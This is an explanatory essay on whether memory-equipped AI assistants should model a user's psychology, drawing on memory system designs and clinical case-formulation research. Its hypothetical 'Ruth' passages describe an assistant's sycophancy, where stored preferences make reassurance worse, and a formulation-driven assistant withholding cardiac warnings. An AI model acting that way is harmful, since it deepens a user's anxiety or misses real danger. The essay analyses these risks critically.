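# Should AI assistants with persistent memory build a model of a user's psychological state?

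## What assistants remember, and what clinicians mean by a case formulation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, which generate text piece by piece from the text they are given. On its own, such a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 the companies that run the assistants have added persistent memory, which stores information about a user from one conversation for use in later ones. Most of the examples in the companies' announcements are mundane, such as a user's diet, job or camera. But people also tell assistants about insomnia, arguments and panic, and persistent memory can store that information too.

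A system's user model is everything it represents about the person it serves, whether in written notes or in the network's activity. The psychological user model is the part that describes emotions, beliefs, habits of thought, vulnerabilities or mental health. Clinical psychologists build something comparable for their patients called a case formulation, a working hypothesis about what a person's problems are, how they arose and what keeps them going. People disagree about whether assistants should have one too. Supporters hope that an assistant with some understanding of why a person keeps asking the same thing would be less inclined to tell them what they want to hear. Critics fear that it would mislabel people, and that a record of someone's vulnerabilities could be leaked or used to manipulate them.

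### How a note gets from one conversation into the next

*Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), a comparison of published memory methods, splits the process into information extraction, memory management, storage and retrieval. The retrieved text then reaches the model through the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes a reply.

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) reports that early systems appended the conversation history to the prompt. But every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and months of chat will overflow it or make each reply slow and expensive. Newer systems therefore keep something shorter than the full history.

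Memory extraction condenses a conversation into brief notes for storage. A language model usually writes the notes, following written instructions. Suppose a user types that she slept badly, that her heart was "doing the flutter thing" and that she looked up symptoms until two. The system might record that on 3 November she slept badly, felt a flutter and searched symptoms until 2 a.m., or it might record that she is anxious about her health. Anyone can check the first note against the conversation, but the second is an interpretation. The wording of the instructions largely determines which one the system writes.

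Some published prompts explicitly call for interpretation. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reproduces the text that its experiments passed to Mem0, a memory system for AI agents. The text instructs Mem0 to include "emotional states and reactions" and "mental health and self-care activities" in short narratives of a person's challenges and aspirations. The extraction prompt in *DimMem* (2026) has a record type named "profile" for what someone "is like long-term", which includes beliefs, values and stable behavior patterns. Both are research systems, so their prompts don't show what commercial assistants store, but they are good evidence that building a psychological user model takes only a line or two of instructions.

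The system then stores each note, often with a date and an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings). In the management stage, it may merge duplicates and replace or delete outdated notes.

When a new message arrives, retrieval software computes its embedding and compares it with those of the stored notes. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, q · m / (|q| |m|), where q is the message's embedding and m is the note's. Values near 1 indicate closely related text. The software picks the few notes that score highest, so a message about a racing heart will retrieve the note on the flutter but not the one on favorite recipes. Because the score measures only similarity of topic, a two-year-old note on the right subject can outrank one from last week unless the developers also weight notes by date.

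In the last step, insertion, the software places the chosen notes in the prompt alongside the user's message. The model's parameters do not change. It processes the notes like any other text, normally without the conversation they came from, so it usually cannot check a slanted note against that conversation before using it in a reply. Some products skip the search and insert a standing summary of the person into every new chat.

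Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, identify two weaknesses in extraction as most systems perform it. The system writes notes before anyone knows what a later conversation will need, and it writes them only once, so without verification an error or invention may stay in memory for a long time. Their method goes back to recover missed events and verify facts one by one, and in their experiments it made memory more complete and answers more accurate. The method suits facts, which can be checked against a sentence in the conversation, but there is usually no such sentence for checking a conclusion about why somebody worries.

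### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of users in February 2024 and dates the launch to that April. The first version, saved memories, was a list. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how the feature developed, says that ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Entries went stale and could also conflict. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose memories include both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

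In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which synthesizes information from many past chats for ChatGPT to carry into new ones. Users no longer have to ask ChatGPT to remember things. In June 2026 the company released a rebuilt version that revises entries as time passes, so a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to run dreaming for free users by about four fifths, which made it practical to extend the system beyond paying subscribers. Users can read a summary of what the process has produced, correct it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up.

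Before Dreaming, a saved memory was typically something the user had stated and asked ChatGPT to keep. Dreaming instead produces a synthesis, which is the system's interpretation of months of conversation. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how companies market memory, describes the content of such a record as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". It also quotes an April 2025 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about systems that "get to know you over your life". OpenAI's tests of the feature cover only recalling facts, following preferences and staying current as dates pass, so a system could pass all of them while holding a mistaken theory of why a user cannot sleep.

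OpenAI's statements about sensitive material have shifted somewhat. At the February 2024 launch, OpenAI wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering things like health details unless the user explicitly asked. On its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns instead that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. According to the same page, the summary may omit details, including some that are "unsuitable for the summary", so a user who reads it may not see everything that shapes the replies. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a matter less but does not delete the source. Even with memory off, ChatGPT still makes limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations, a use that OpenAI keeps separate from personalization.

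Anthropic, which makes Claude, took a more restrictive approach to the same question. Claude's memory reached all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*. At that time, Claude summarized conversations after they ended. Since August, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude has saved short topic files during the conversation, and users can open, edit or delete each one. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religious beliefs or politics. Users can opt in, and they then see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. Even then, Claude does not store a few things, such as government ID numbers and immigration status. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats directly and link back to the originals, according to Anthropic's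 *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. On a plain reading of the default, Claude should not keep a note about a user's health anxiety unless the user has allowed it.

Google's Gemini started with explicit instructions, and *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". In November 2026 Google began rolling out a page that also shows what Gemini has gathered from conversations. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the page sorts details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and that users can edit entries and view past changes. Officially only adult subscribers in the United States have access, though Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad. Google's *Gemini Apps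 Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the data Google collects, and gives the user's consent as the legal basis for the Memory feature under European Union and British law.

So all three products can keep far more than a list of what a user likes, and none of the three companies presents its memory as a clinical model of the user. Audits of real accounts are needed to show what the systems have actually written about people.

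### What a case formulation contains

*How reliable are case formulations?* (Flinn, Braham and das Nair, 2014) takes its definition from the Division of Clinical Psychology, a British professional body. In a formulation, a clinician draws together what they have learned in assessment and uses psychological theory to describe the client's problem, how it developed and what maintains it. The content varies with the clinician's theoretical approach. A cognitive therapist looks mostly at thoughts and beliefs, and a psychodynamic therapist looks mostly at unconscious processes. A formulation may cover a single problem or all of a person's difficulties.

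An invented case illustrates the usual parts. Ruth is thirty-six and has health anxiety, a fear of serious illness that persists despite medical reassurance. Most nights she feels a flutter in her chest. Her doctor examined her in the spring, recorded her heartbeat and told her the flutter was a harmless extra beat.

A cognitive-behavioral formulation would begin with a problem list: fear of heart disease, poor sleep, and hours lost to looking up symptoms. It would then cover the triggers, which for Ruth are lying still in a quiet room and, some weeks, a news item about a sudden death. The history might include her father's heart attack when she was twelve and the belief she took from it that bodies fail without warning. The maintaining factors are the things that keep a problem going, whatever first caused it. When Ruth asks somebody whether she is all right and hears that she is, she feels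 better for an hour, and that relief makes her more likely to ask again. She never finds out that the fear would have faded by itself, and because she is now listening for her heartbeat, she notices more flutters. The clinician uses the formulation to make predictions. If reassurance is maintaining the fear, putting off the question should feel worse at first but lead to fewer bad nights within some weeks. If that doesn't happen, the clinician has to revise the hypothesis.

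The parts of a case formulation range from what anyone in the room could observe to what comes only from theory. Flinn and colleagues report that clinicians agree less on the parts that rely more on theory.

Readiness to revise is the part of case formulation most relevant to software. *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity*, a 2026 viewpoint article by Jewell, McAlister and colleagues on memory in mental health chatbots, stresses that clinicians keep changing a formulation as sessions accumulate, rather than treating it as a static record of what a client has said. The article contrasts this with memory built for personalization, which may record that a user often talks about work stress but not whether the stress has grown over the past month. If two people report the same moderate stress, but one is improving and the other is getting worse, a system that stores only topics will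 answer them identically. The article argues from clinical practice and reports no trial, and three of its six authors work for Yuna Health, whose product it uses as an illustration. Still, the distinction holds up without the product, and Ruth's case shows how much it matters which kind of record an assistant keeps.

| Type of record | What it might hold about Ruth | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
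| List of preferences | Likes reassurance; prefers short answers | Whether getting what she likes is good for her |
| Personality profile | Prone to negative emotion; conscientious | What sets off the fear on a given night |
| Diagnosis | Illness anxiety disorder | Why the disorder persists in her case |
| Case formulation | Reassurance calms her for an hour and keeps the worry going | Whether tonight's flutter is harmless |

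Unlike a diagnosis or a personality profile, a case formulation includes a claim about what causes Ruth's problem. A diagnosis uses criteria that clinicians share to group her with many other people. This is useful for research and for choosing among treatments, but two people with the same diagnosis may need quite different advice. A personality profile compares her with the general population and would look much the same if she had no problem.

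It also has to distinguish states, which are passing conditions such as being frightened at eleven tonight, from traits, which are tendencies that stay fairly stable over time and across situations. Clinicians have trouble telling the two apart at a first meeting, because a person in crisis can look like a person who is always that way. Extraction makes this harder. A model instructed to record emotional states stores a mood that lasted an evening as a sentence with no end date, and a model asked what someone "is like long-term" may answer from a single conversation. OpenAI's dreaming can update the memory of the Singapore trip once July ends, but a low mood has no set end date, so unless the person mentions feeling better, the system has no basis for updating its record.

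### One question, asked most nights

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In the familiar cases, the assistant sacrifices accuracy by praising a weak business plan or giving way on a fact when the user pushes back. Ruth's case concerns her interests. When she asks whether the flutter is dangerous, the assistant truthfully tells her it almost certainly isn't. That answer may still be sycophantic, because the reassurance she is asking for keeps her ill.

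Without memory, the assistant treats Ruth's question as new every night. It replies that such flutters are common and usually harmless, that caffeine and tiredness can bring them on, and that she should get medical help at once if she has chest pain, faints or struggles for breath. This is a good reply to a stranger asking once, but Ruth has now had it about forty times. Someone can see the mistake only by reading the conversations together, and this is the best argument for giving the assistant a memory.

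Suppose next that the system has stored Ruth's preference for reassurance when she is worried about her health. The reply gets warmer and quicker. It opens by telling her that her heart is fine, reminds her that the doctor agreed, and perhaps leaves out the warning signs because they upset her last time. Ruth would rate this reply highly, and it would pass a test of whether the assistant follows stored preferences. The stored note is correct, but it helps the assistant give her more efficiently the reassurance that maintains the problem, so memory has made the sycophancy worse.

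With a formulation in the prompt, the assistant has different information: she asks about the same flutter most nights, her doctor has examined it, the relief is brief, and reassurance seems to keep the worry going. The reply might acknowledge that she is frightened, mention that she has asked about this on many recent evenings, and ask whether anything about the flutter is different tonight. If nothing is, the assistant would not give another verdict, and would suggest that she leave the question for half an hour and see whether the fear changes. She may well dislike this reply, and it may be the first one to help her. It also commits the assistant to a prediction that she will ask less often over the coming weeks. If she doesn't, the formulation is wrong or incomplete and should be changed.

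Suppose the extra beats in spring were harmless, but in November Ruth develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. She may even have had it all along, since a short recording can miss a rhythm disturbance that comes and goes. She writes that the flutter is happening again. Her message looks like the forty before it, so the assistant takes it for reassurance-seeking, decides that the kind response is to withhold reassurance, and suggests waiting half an hour. Doctors call this error diagnostic overshadowing, the habit of attributing a physical symptom to a psychiatric condition already in the notes. An assistant with no memory does better here, because its stock reply still includes the warning signs.

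The assistant could ask about those signs every time before it applies the formulation. This would help, but for someone with health anxiety, going through a list of cardiac symptoms at bedtime is itself a kind of checking, and a nightly safety question can become a new ritual that feeds the fear. A therapist faces the same dilemma but can send Ruth for another recording and see whether she is pale. The assistant has only what she types. It also doesn't know that the flutter is harmless, because it has only a condensed note of her report of what a doctor told her months ago. Jewell and colleagues would let signs of acute danger override longer-term patterns, but the signs they name are psychological, such as hopelessness or expressed intent, so signs of heart trouble would need a separate rule.

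A single unnecessary reassurance does Ruth little harm, since the damage comes from repetition, but wrongly withholding a warning even once could harm her greatly. A formulation could therefore be right on thirty-nine nights out of forty and still be a bad basis for action if the assistant uses it to answer the medical question as well as the psychological one.

Whether assistants should build such models depends on four claims that research can test separately. The first is that the model can be accurate, meaning that a system reading Ruth's messages would reach the same formulation as a competent clinician, and that competent clinicians would agree with one another. The second is that having the model helps. A correct formulation might make no difference to how she is doing in six months if a standard treatment would have served her equally well. The third is that the model reduces harmful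 agreement, even though the stored preference shows how easily knowledge of a person can increase it. The fourth is that the risks can be contained. These include the missed arrhythmia, a wrong label that nobody corrects, the use of her fears to persuade her, and the exposure of the file to people she never meant to read it.

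## Studies of whether clinicians agree on a formulation

If ten competent clinicians read Ruth's messages and gave ten different explanations, nobody could say which one an assistant should match. Researchers have studied how much clinicians agree since the 1960s. They typically give several clinicians the same recording, transcript or case description and compare what the clinicians write, or how they rate a list of possible explanations.

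These studies measure inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent judges agree about the same case. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, but it includes matches that occur by chance. Two clinicians who write "low self-esteem" about nearly every patient will often agree, whether or not they have paid attention to the patient in question. Kappa, a statistic for judgments that use categories, corrects for chance agreement. For ratings on a scale, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, which normally runs from 0 (no agreement beyond chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

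### The consensus problem

In 1966 Philip Seitz reported on six psychoanalysts who had spent three years trying to agree on formulations. According to Flinn and colleagues, the group succeeded in very few cases. Seitz thought the analysts drew overly complex inferences, trusted their intuitive impressions without checking them, and focused on different aspects of the same person. Spencer (2024), in *Case Formulation in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis*, quotes his remark that "each of us tends to be only partly right".

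Lester Luborsky addressed the problem in 1977 by giving clinicians less to decide. In his method, the core conflictual relationship theme, judges work from about ten episodes in which the patient describes dealing with another person. For each episode, they note what the patient wished for, how the other person responded and how the patient reacted. The most frequent wish, response and reaction make up the theme. Ruth, for example, might wish for someone to look after her, get a quick "you're fine" in response, and react by worrying more. In 1988, Crits-Christoph and colleagues applied the method to 35 patients and had judges translate the themes into standard categories. The kappas were .61 for both wishes and patients' reactions, and .70 for other people's responses.

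Later results were weaker. Spencer reports that when Tallberg and colleagues tried the method on 52 Norwegian patients in 2020, the average kappa was .41, and only .33 for wishes. Part of the drop is statistical, because the 1988 team used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and tends to be higher. Clinicians also agree more when someone else has already narrowed down the evidence and the possible answers. In 1988 other judges had already picked out the episodes and dropped the incomplete ones, whereas the Norwegian clinicians listened to recordings of whole interviews.

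### Eighteen studies, then thirty-two

Flinn and colleagues searched five databases in April 2014, found 4,318 records and kept 18 studies. These covered 152 clients and about 550 people who wrote or rated formulations. The reviewers accepted only peer-reviewed work in English and left out studies in which all the formulators were students. They used a published scale to grade intraclass correlations as slight (.1 to .4), fair (.4 to .6), moderate (.6 to .8) or substantial (above .8).

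Most of the variation in agreement was within studies. In six of the 18, agreement ranged from slight to substantial, depending on the patient or the part of the formulation, and in one the range began at virtually no agreement. Only one study, by Muran, Segal and Samstag in 1994, found substantial agreement throughout, and its design made agreement easy. The therapist, an observer and the client rated how relevant a set of scenarios was to the client, and the researchers had deliberately included some that fitted less well. Telling a good description from a poor one is much easier than writing a good one. Flinn and colleagues also found no evidence of blinding in 11 of the 18 studies.

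Spencer's thesis extends the search to April 2024 and includes 32 studies with 525 clients. Reliability again ranged from poor to excellent, and the studies differed too much for Spencer to combine them into one estimate. Flinn and colleagues found somewhat higher reliability for psychodynamic formulations, though they suspected that the methods had inflated it, while Spencer found higher reliability for cognitive ones. Flinn and colleagues also thought training probably helped, but Spencer saw no general association across the larger set of studies.

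Neither ranking of the schools deserves much weight, because the studies measured different things under one name. Spencer distinguishes five:

- whether clinicians write similar formulations independently
- whether they match an expert's
- whether judges can match a formulation to its case
- whether a formulation stays the same over time
- whether coders agree on how to divide and label the text of a formulation somebody else wrote

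The last of these does not concern agreement about a patient, but it is much of the reason that formulations tied to no particular theory did best in Spencer's review. That category contains only three studies. In another of them, by Hartley and colleagues, 50 staff from psychiatric wards scored 22 percent against an expert panel's formulation. Staff scored nothing for an item they left out, so that figure does not distinguish short answers from wrong ones.

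### Agreement on problems, less on causes

It is more useful to compare agreement on different parts of a single formulation. *Interrater Reliability of Cognitive-Behavioral Case Formulations* (Persons, Mooney and Padesky, 1995) tested overt problems and underlying mechanisms separately. The 46 clinicians heard a full first interview with one anxious, depressed client and twelve minutes of a first interview with another. They listed each client's problems, then rated how far various beliefs about the self, other people and the world applied. According to Spencer, agreement with the experts' problem list ranged from 67 to 100 percent for the client they heard in full and from 13 to 98 percent for the other. For the underlying beliefs, the reliability of a single clinician's ratings ranged from .07 to .70, averaging .46.

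In 1999, Persons and Bertagnolli tested whether clinicians disagreed about clients' beliefs because they had different situations in mind. A person may feel incompetent when speaking in public but capable at home, so clinicians thinking of different situations would give different ratings. They asked 47 clinicians to rate two clients' beliefs both in general and within specific situations, but specifying the situation did not improve agreement. The clinicians identified about two thirds of the clients' overt problems, but the reliability of a single clinician's belief ratings was only .13 to .66. Neither training nor experience predicted which clinicians would agree with the others.

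In *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation*, Kuyken, Fothergill and colleagues (2005) gave 115 mental health practitioners the same case at training workshops. The practitioners filled in a standard diagram designed by the cognitive therapist Judith Beck, who also supplied a benchmark formulation. They agreed with one another and with Beck on most descriptive items, but agreed less on items that called for more theory. Spencer gives the range of agreement with Beck as 7 to 73 percent, depending on the item. The researchers also graded the quality of the formulations and judged only 44 percent to be at least good enough. More experienced and accredited practitioners generally did better, with some exceptions. For example, students who had not yet qualified were more likely than accredited therapists to name the core belief "I'm unlovable", which was in Beck's formulation.

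Dudley and colleagues (2010) found the same gradient with psychosis. They showed more than 80 clinicians a half-hour video in which a psychologist played a patient, and compared the clinicians' formulations with those of three experts. Agreement was 91.6 percent for overt behavior and lower for core beliefs and dysfunctional assumptions. The two reviews give different lowest figures for this study, 8.9 percent in Flinn and colleagues and 32.2 percent in Spencer.

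In most of these studies the clinicians filled in a form or chose from a list. *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language* (Sørbye, Dahl and colleagues, 2019) examined free-text formulations, which are closer to what an assistant would produce. Seven experienced therapists listened to recordings of two-hour interviews with 100 patients and independently wrote 425 formulations in everyday words. Raters then read the formulations in pairs, without knowing whether both described the same patient, and scored their similarity from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that half the phrases matched in meaning. Pairs about the same patient averaged 4.6, compared with 1.9 for pairs about different patients.

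So the formulations clearly carried information about the individual, but two experienced therapists who had heard the same two hours overlapped on only a little more than half of what they wrote. The same-patient score was 4.8 for early life events and 3.9 for the inferred mechanism, which explains why the person has the problem. The study's most prominent figure, an intraclass correlation of .82, measures how well the raters agreed with each other about similarity. It is easy to misread, because raters can agree perfectly that two formulations share only half their content.

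People can also disagree about how to describe a case. In 1983 Wilson and Evans gave 118 participants written descriptions of three fictional children, and agreement on the children's problems was only 30 to 43 percent. Agreement was also low on which behaviors to treat. Even choosing which of several visible difficulties matters most takes judgment, and a memory system makes that kind of choice whenever it condenses a long conversation into two or three notes.

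What the assistant might store about Ruth falls at different points on this gradient. Clinicians would very likely agree that she looks up symptoms until two and asks the same question most nights, because this is description. Agreement is poor on core beliefs, such as her belief that bodies fail without warning. The claim that matters most for the assistant's reply, that reassurance keeps the worry going, falls somewhere between the two. Its nearest equivalent in the study by Kuyken and colleagues is probably compensatory strategies, cognitive therapists' term for the things people do to cope with a painful belief. Spencer describes agreement on those as moderate.

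Agreement might be lower in real practice, because the participants in each study worked from the same material. Two clinicians who met Ruth separately would ask different questions and hear different answers. An assistant's replies would also shape what she tells it.

### Why averaging judges raises the figure

Some of the highest reliabilities in this literature are for ratings averaged across a group of judges. Flinn and colleagues warn that this pooling can inflate the result, which is an arithmetic effect of averaging.

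Suppose each clinician's rating consists of a part that all the clinicians share and an error peculiar to that clinician. The reliability of one clinician, r, is the shared part's proportion of the total variance, and the error makes up the remaining 1 − r. If researchers average the ratings of k clinicians, the shared part stays the same, but the errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so their variance shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is then

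r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The Spearman–Brown formula uses the reliability of a single rater to predict the reliability of an average across several raters. Mumma and Smith's 2001 study provides an example. Ten clinicians rated short scenarios that other clinicians had written about four patients, each describing a distressing kind of situation and how the patient typically responds to it. The lowest reliability for a single rater was .33. For ten raters, the formula gives 10 × .33 / (1 + 9 × .33) = 3.3 / 3.97, or .83, which matches the figure Mumma and Smith report for the average of all ten. On the scale that Flinn and colleagues used, averaging moves the reliability of these ratings from slight to substantial without any individual clinician getting better at the task.

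Three other studies give both figures. Two are the ones by Persons and her co-authors. In the third, a 1986 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, four or five clinicians rated statements about each of five patients.

| Study | Judges averaged | Reliability of one judge | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 1986 | 4 or 5 | .14 to .88 | .39 to .97 |
| Persons and colleagues, 1995 | 5 | .07 to .70 | .27 to .92 |
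| Persons and Bertagnolli, 1999 | 5 | .13 to .66 | .44 to .91 |
| Mumma and Smith, 2001 | 10 | .33 to .63 | .83 to .94 |

The formula reproduces the last column almost exactly from the one before it. The higher figures are therefore correct for a panel's average opinion, and misleading only as a guide to what one clinician would say. Spencer infers from them that supervision and team formulation may improve reliability. This is plausible, but the arithmetic supports it only when team members form their views separately and then combine them. If they talk first, the team may adopt its most confident member's error.

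An assistant's note is one judge's view, so the relevant column is the one for a single judge. Running the model ten times on the same conversation and keeping whatever most runs agree on would not remove errors that the model repeats. The runs use the same parameters, instructions and text, so a model that tends to infer a fear of abandonment in everyone will probably infer one every time.

Errors that recur across runs can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging. In an example where r is again .33 and half of the model's error variance recurs on every run, two runs would agree with each other at about .67, and the formula would put the reliability of a ten-run average at .95. But only .47 of the variance in that average would reflect what independent clinicians share, compared with .83 for ten clinicians, and more runs could not raise it much above .50. Models from different companies might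 share fewer errors, though they learn from much of the same text.

Research on stability over time has a similar limitation. Flinn and colleagues found only one test–retest study, in which Collins and Messer (1991) asked a panel of five clinicians to formulate two cases, then formulate them again three months later without new information about the clients. The panel kept 85 to 97 percent of its items for one client and 90 to 96 percent for the other. This is good evidence that the panel was consistent, but the study did not test whether the clinicians would have revised their view if the clients had changed. That test is more important because a formulation is supposed to be a provisional hypothesis. Spencer counts a second retest study, but there the clients rated scenarios about themselves after each therapy session, so it mostly measures how consistently people describe themselves.

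### Agreement and accuracy

Clinicians can agree on a formulation that is wrong about the person, so reliability does not guarantee validity. They may, for instance, all apply the same stereotype. Caston and Martin designed a test for this in 1993, using one patient's first five hours of psychoanalysis. Two analysts wrote a series of propositions about the patient. Four others rated the propositions after reading the transcripts, and another four rated them without reading the transcripts.

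If the two groups' ratings matched, the agreement would have come from general ideas about patients rather than from anything specific to this patient. In most areas, the analysts who had read the transcripts agreed more with one another than with those who had not, so the transcripts did matter. For the patient's inferred wishes, however, correlations between readers and non-readers ranged from .31 to .87, and those among readers from .02 to .91. Someone who has never met a person can evidently produce some of what looks like insight into that person's wishes. A language model trained on many descriptions of anxious people could likewise produce a convincing account of Ruth from the words "health anxiety" alone.

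The best check is whether a formulation predicts something. Mumma and Mooney's *Comparing the Validity of Alternative Cognitive Case Formulations* (2007) tested two formulations of one client with depression and generalized anxiety. An expert and a trainee watched the same video interview, and each proposed certain beliefs as the source of the client's distress. The client then completed daily ratings for 81 days. According to Spencer, the two formulations overlapped considerably, with an average correlation of .78 between the expert's proposed beliefs and the trainee's. But the expert's accounted for about 46 percent of the day-to-day variation in distress, and the trainee's for 23 percent. An ordinary agreement study would have shown good agreement and missed this difference. This was a single client, and the expert was also the study's first author, so the gap may not generalize. But an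 assistant that talks to somebody most nights could use the same method, collecting daily ratings with their consent and checking its own hypothesis against them.

Low reliability limits validity. In standard test theory, a rating cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. With a reliability of .33, a single rater's ratings can correlate with an outcome at no more than about .57.

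The same ceiling complicates comparisons of language models' formulations with clinicians'. A model that captured exactly what clinicians have in common would still correlate at only about .57 with one clinician of that reliability. A mediocre match with a single expert's formulation therefore does not show that the model is worse than a clinician. A high rating from readers does not show that the formulation is right either, because fluent writing can make a stereotype persuasive. A fair test would have several clinicians formulate each case independently and compare the model's agreement with them to their agreement with each other. It would also score observed problems and inferred causes separately, since a model could do well overall by summarizing the problems accurately and guessing at the causes.

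Some clinicians reject the assumption behind all these studies. Gillian Butler, a clinical psychologist, argued in 2006 that low reliability is inevitable because there is no single correct way to formulate a case. Butler sees formulations as guesses guided by theory, and thinks several may be equally valuable, but accepts that a formulation can also be obviously wrong. One therapist might begin with Ruth's nightly requests for reassurance and another with her father's heart attack, and both might help her. Sørbye and colleagues' results fit this view quite well, since two formulations that share half their content need not contradict each other in the rest.

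Butler's argument is a reasonable defense of therapists, who can discuss a formulation with the client and drop it when it doesn't work. It applies less well to an assistant with persistent memory, which normally stores one version and inserts it into later conversations without the alternatives. If several formulations are defensible, the assistant should at least record that its version is one of them. Flinn and colleagues also point out that clinicians who disagree about the cause may treat different things, and that the effect on outcomes is unclear. The disagreement matters little if patients do equally well whichever formulation their therapist adopts, but only treatment trials can settle whether they do.

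## Trials of whether formulation and progress tracking help patients

Treatment trials can test formulations without anyone having to decide which formulation is right. Researchers randomly assign patients to therapists who plan treatment from an individual formulation or to therapists who follow the same manual for everyone, then compare how much the patients improve. If a formulation contains useful information about a patient, the patients treated from individual formulations should improve more.

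Most of these studies report Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. If scores follow a normal curve, the chance that a random patient from the better group does better than a random patient from the other is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d of 0.2 gives a 56 percent chance, compared with 50 percent if there is no difference between the groups.

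### Four early trials

In an early trial, published in 1992, Schulte and colleagues compared three treatments in 120 phobic patients. Some received standardized exposure, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear until the fear fades. Others received a plan that a therapist had designed after analyzing their particular problem, and the rest received a plan designed for a different patient in the trial. Patients given their own plan did no better than those given someone else's, which suggests that the individual analysis did not help. Standardized exposure had the best results, at least by the end of treatment.

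Schulte (1996), in *Tailor-made and standardized therapy*, concluded that for some disorders a diagnosis is enough to choose the treatment. The therapist still has to tailor some of the work, such as by turning general rules into steps a particular patient can follow and getting the patient to take part. For example, a manual may prescribe exposure for a fear of heights, but the therapist has to find out which places the patient avoids.

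A Dutch trial of obsessive–compulsive disorder also found no advantage for individualized treatment, though the researchers had expected one. Emmelkamp, Bouman and Blaauw (1994), in *Individualized versus standardized therapy*, assigned 22 patients either to cognitive-behavioral therapy based on an analysis of each case or to standardized exposure. Both groups improved on obsessions and compulsions, general distress and depressed mood.

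Two other trials gave formulation some support. In 1989 Jacobson and colleagues compared a fixed program of marital therapy with a version that therapists could adapt to each couple, in a sample of about thirty couples. Both groups did about equally well by the end of therapy, but six months later couples from the fixed program were more likely to have gotten worse again. This difference may not be due to formulation, because a therapist who is free to stay on a topic may get better results without any theory of what keeps the couple arguing.

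Ghaderi (2006), in *Does individualization matter?*, assigned 50 patients with bulimia to manual-based therapy or to therapy guided by a functional analysis, an account of what triggers and maintains each patient's behavior. This is about as close as any trial has come to testing the kind of note an assistant might keep about Ruth. The groups did not differ on most measures, but the individualized group did better on stopping binges, worries about eating and dissatisfaction with body shape. Eight of the ten patients who did not respond to treatment were in the manual group. If the groups were equal in size, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The individualized therapy was also broader than the manual, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of fitting treatment to the person from that of its wider scope. Ghaderi called the support for individualizing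 therapy preliminary and asked for a larger replication with blind assessment.

A finding of "no significant difference" in these trials doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm, because the trials were too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group. Emmelkamp and colleagues had about eleven per group, so they could reliably detect only an effect of 1.2 or more, which is larger than the effect of most psychotherapy compared with no treatment. Ghaderi's trial could detect about 0.8, and Schulte's about 0.6. Detecting a true advantage of 0.2 would take about 400 patients per group.

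### Personalized treatment in the larger reviews

Pooling trials gets around the problem of small samples. *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions* (Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2023) reviewed 17 randomized trials with 7,617 patients. Fourteen of the trials compared personalized with standardized treatment. Eight of these favored personalization, five found no difference, and one, Schulte's, favored the standard treatment. Of the eight favorable results, three held only for some of the patients and one held for only one of three main outcomes.

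Nine trials, with 5,134 patients, reported enough data to combine. The pooled advantage of personalization was 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.39). Without the two trials at high risk of bias, the advantage fell to 0.14, but the results were more consistent. The reviewers convert this to one additional good outcome for about every 12.7 patients treated. That is 79 per thousand, which is still worthwhile for a health service that has to treat everyone anyway. The article gives 127 per thousand, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

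Very little of this evidence is about formulation, however. In the review, "personalized" treatment includes sending sicker patients to more intensive care, using an algorithm to choose between two therapies, and picking online modules to match a patient's symptoms, none of which requires explaining why the patient is ill. Only two of the 17 trials tailored treatment to a case conceptualization, another name for a formulation. The review does not include the trials by Emmelkamp and colleagues and by Ghaderi, which were smaller than its smallest trial, with 54 participants.

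The subgroup results are only suggestive. Trials that tailored treatment to the individual had a larger average effect (0.37), but there were only four of them, their results varied widely, and the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.74. Personalization by explicit rules or guidelines had a larger effect than personalization by a clinician's informal judgment (0.26 versus 0.06). However, the two trials that used informal judgment were also the only two that chose between whole therapies. Nye and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell which feature was responsible, so the comparison isn't clear evidence against intuitive formulation.

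Expectation may also explain part of the benefit. In most of the trials, patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms. Patients who are told that a program was designed for them may report feeling better for that reason alone, and the same would be true of people using an assistant that advertises how well it knows them.

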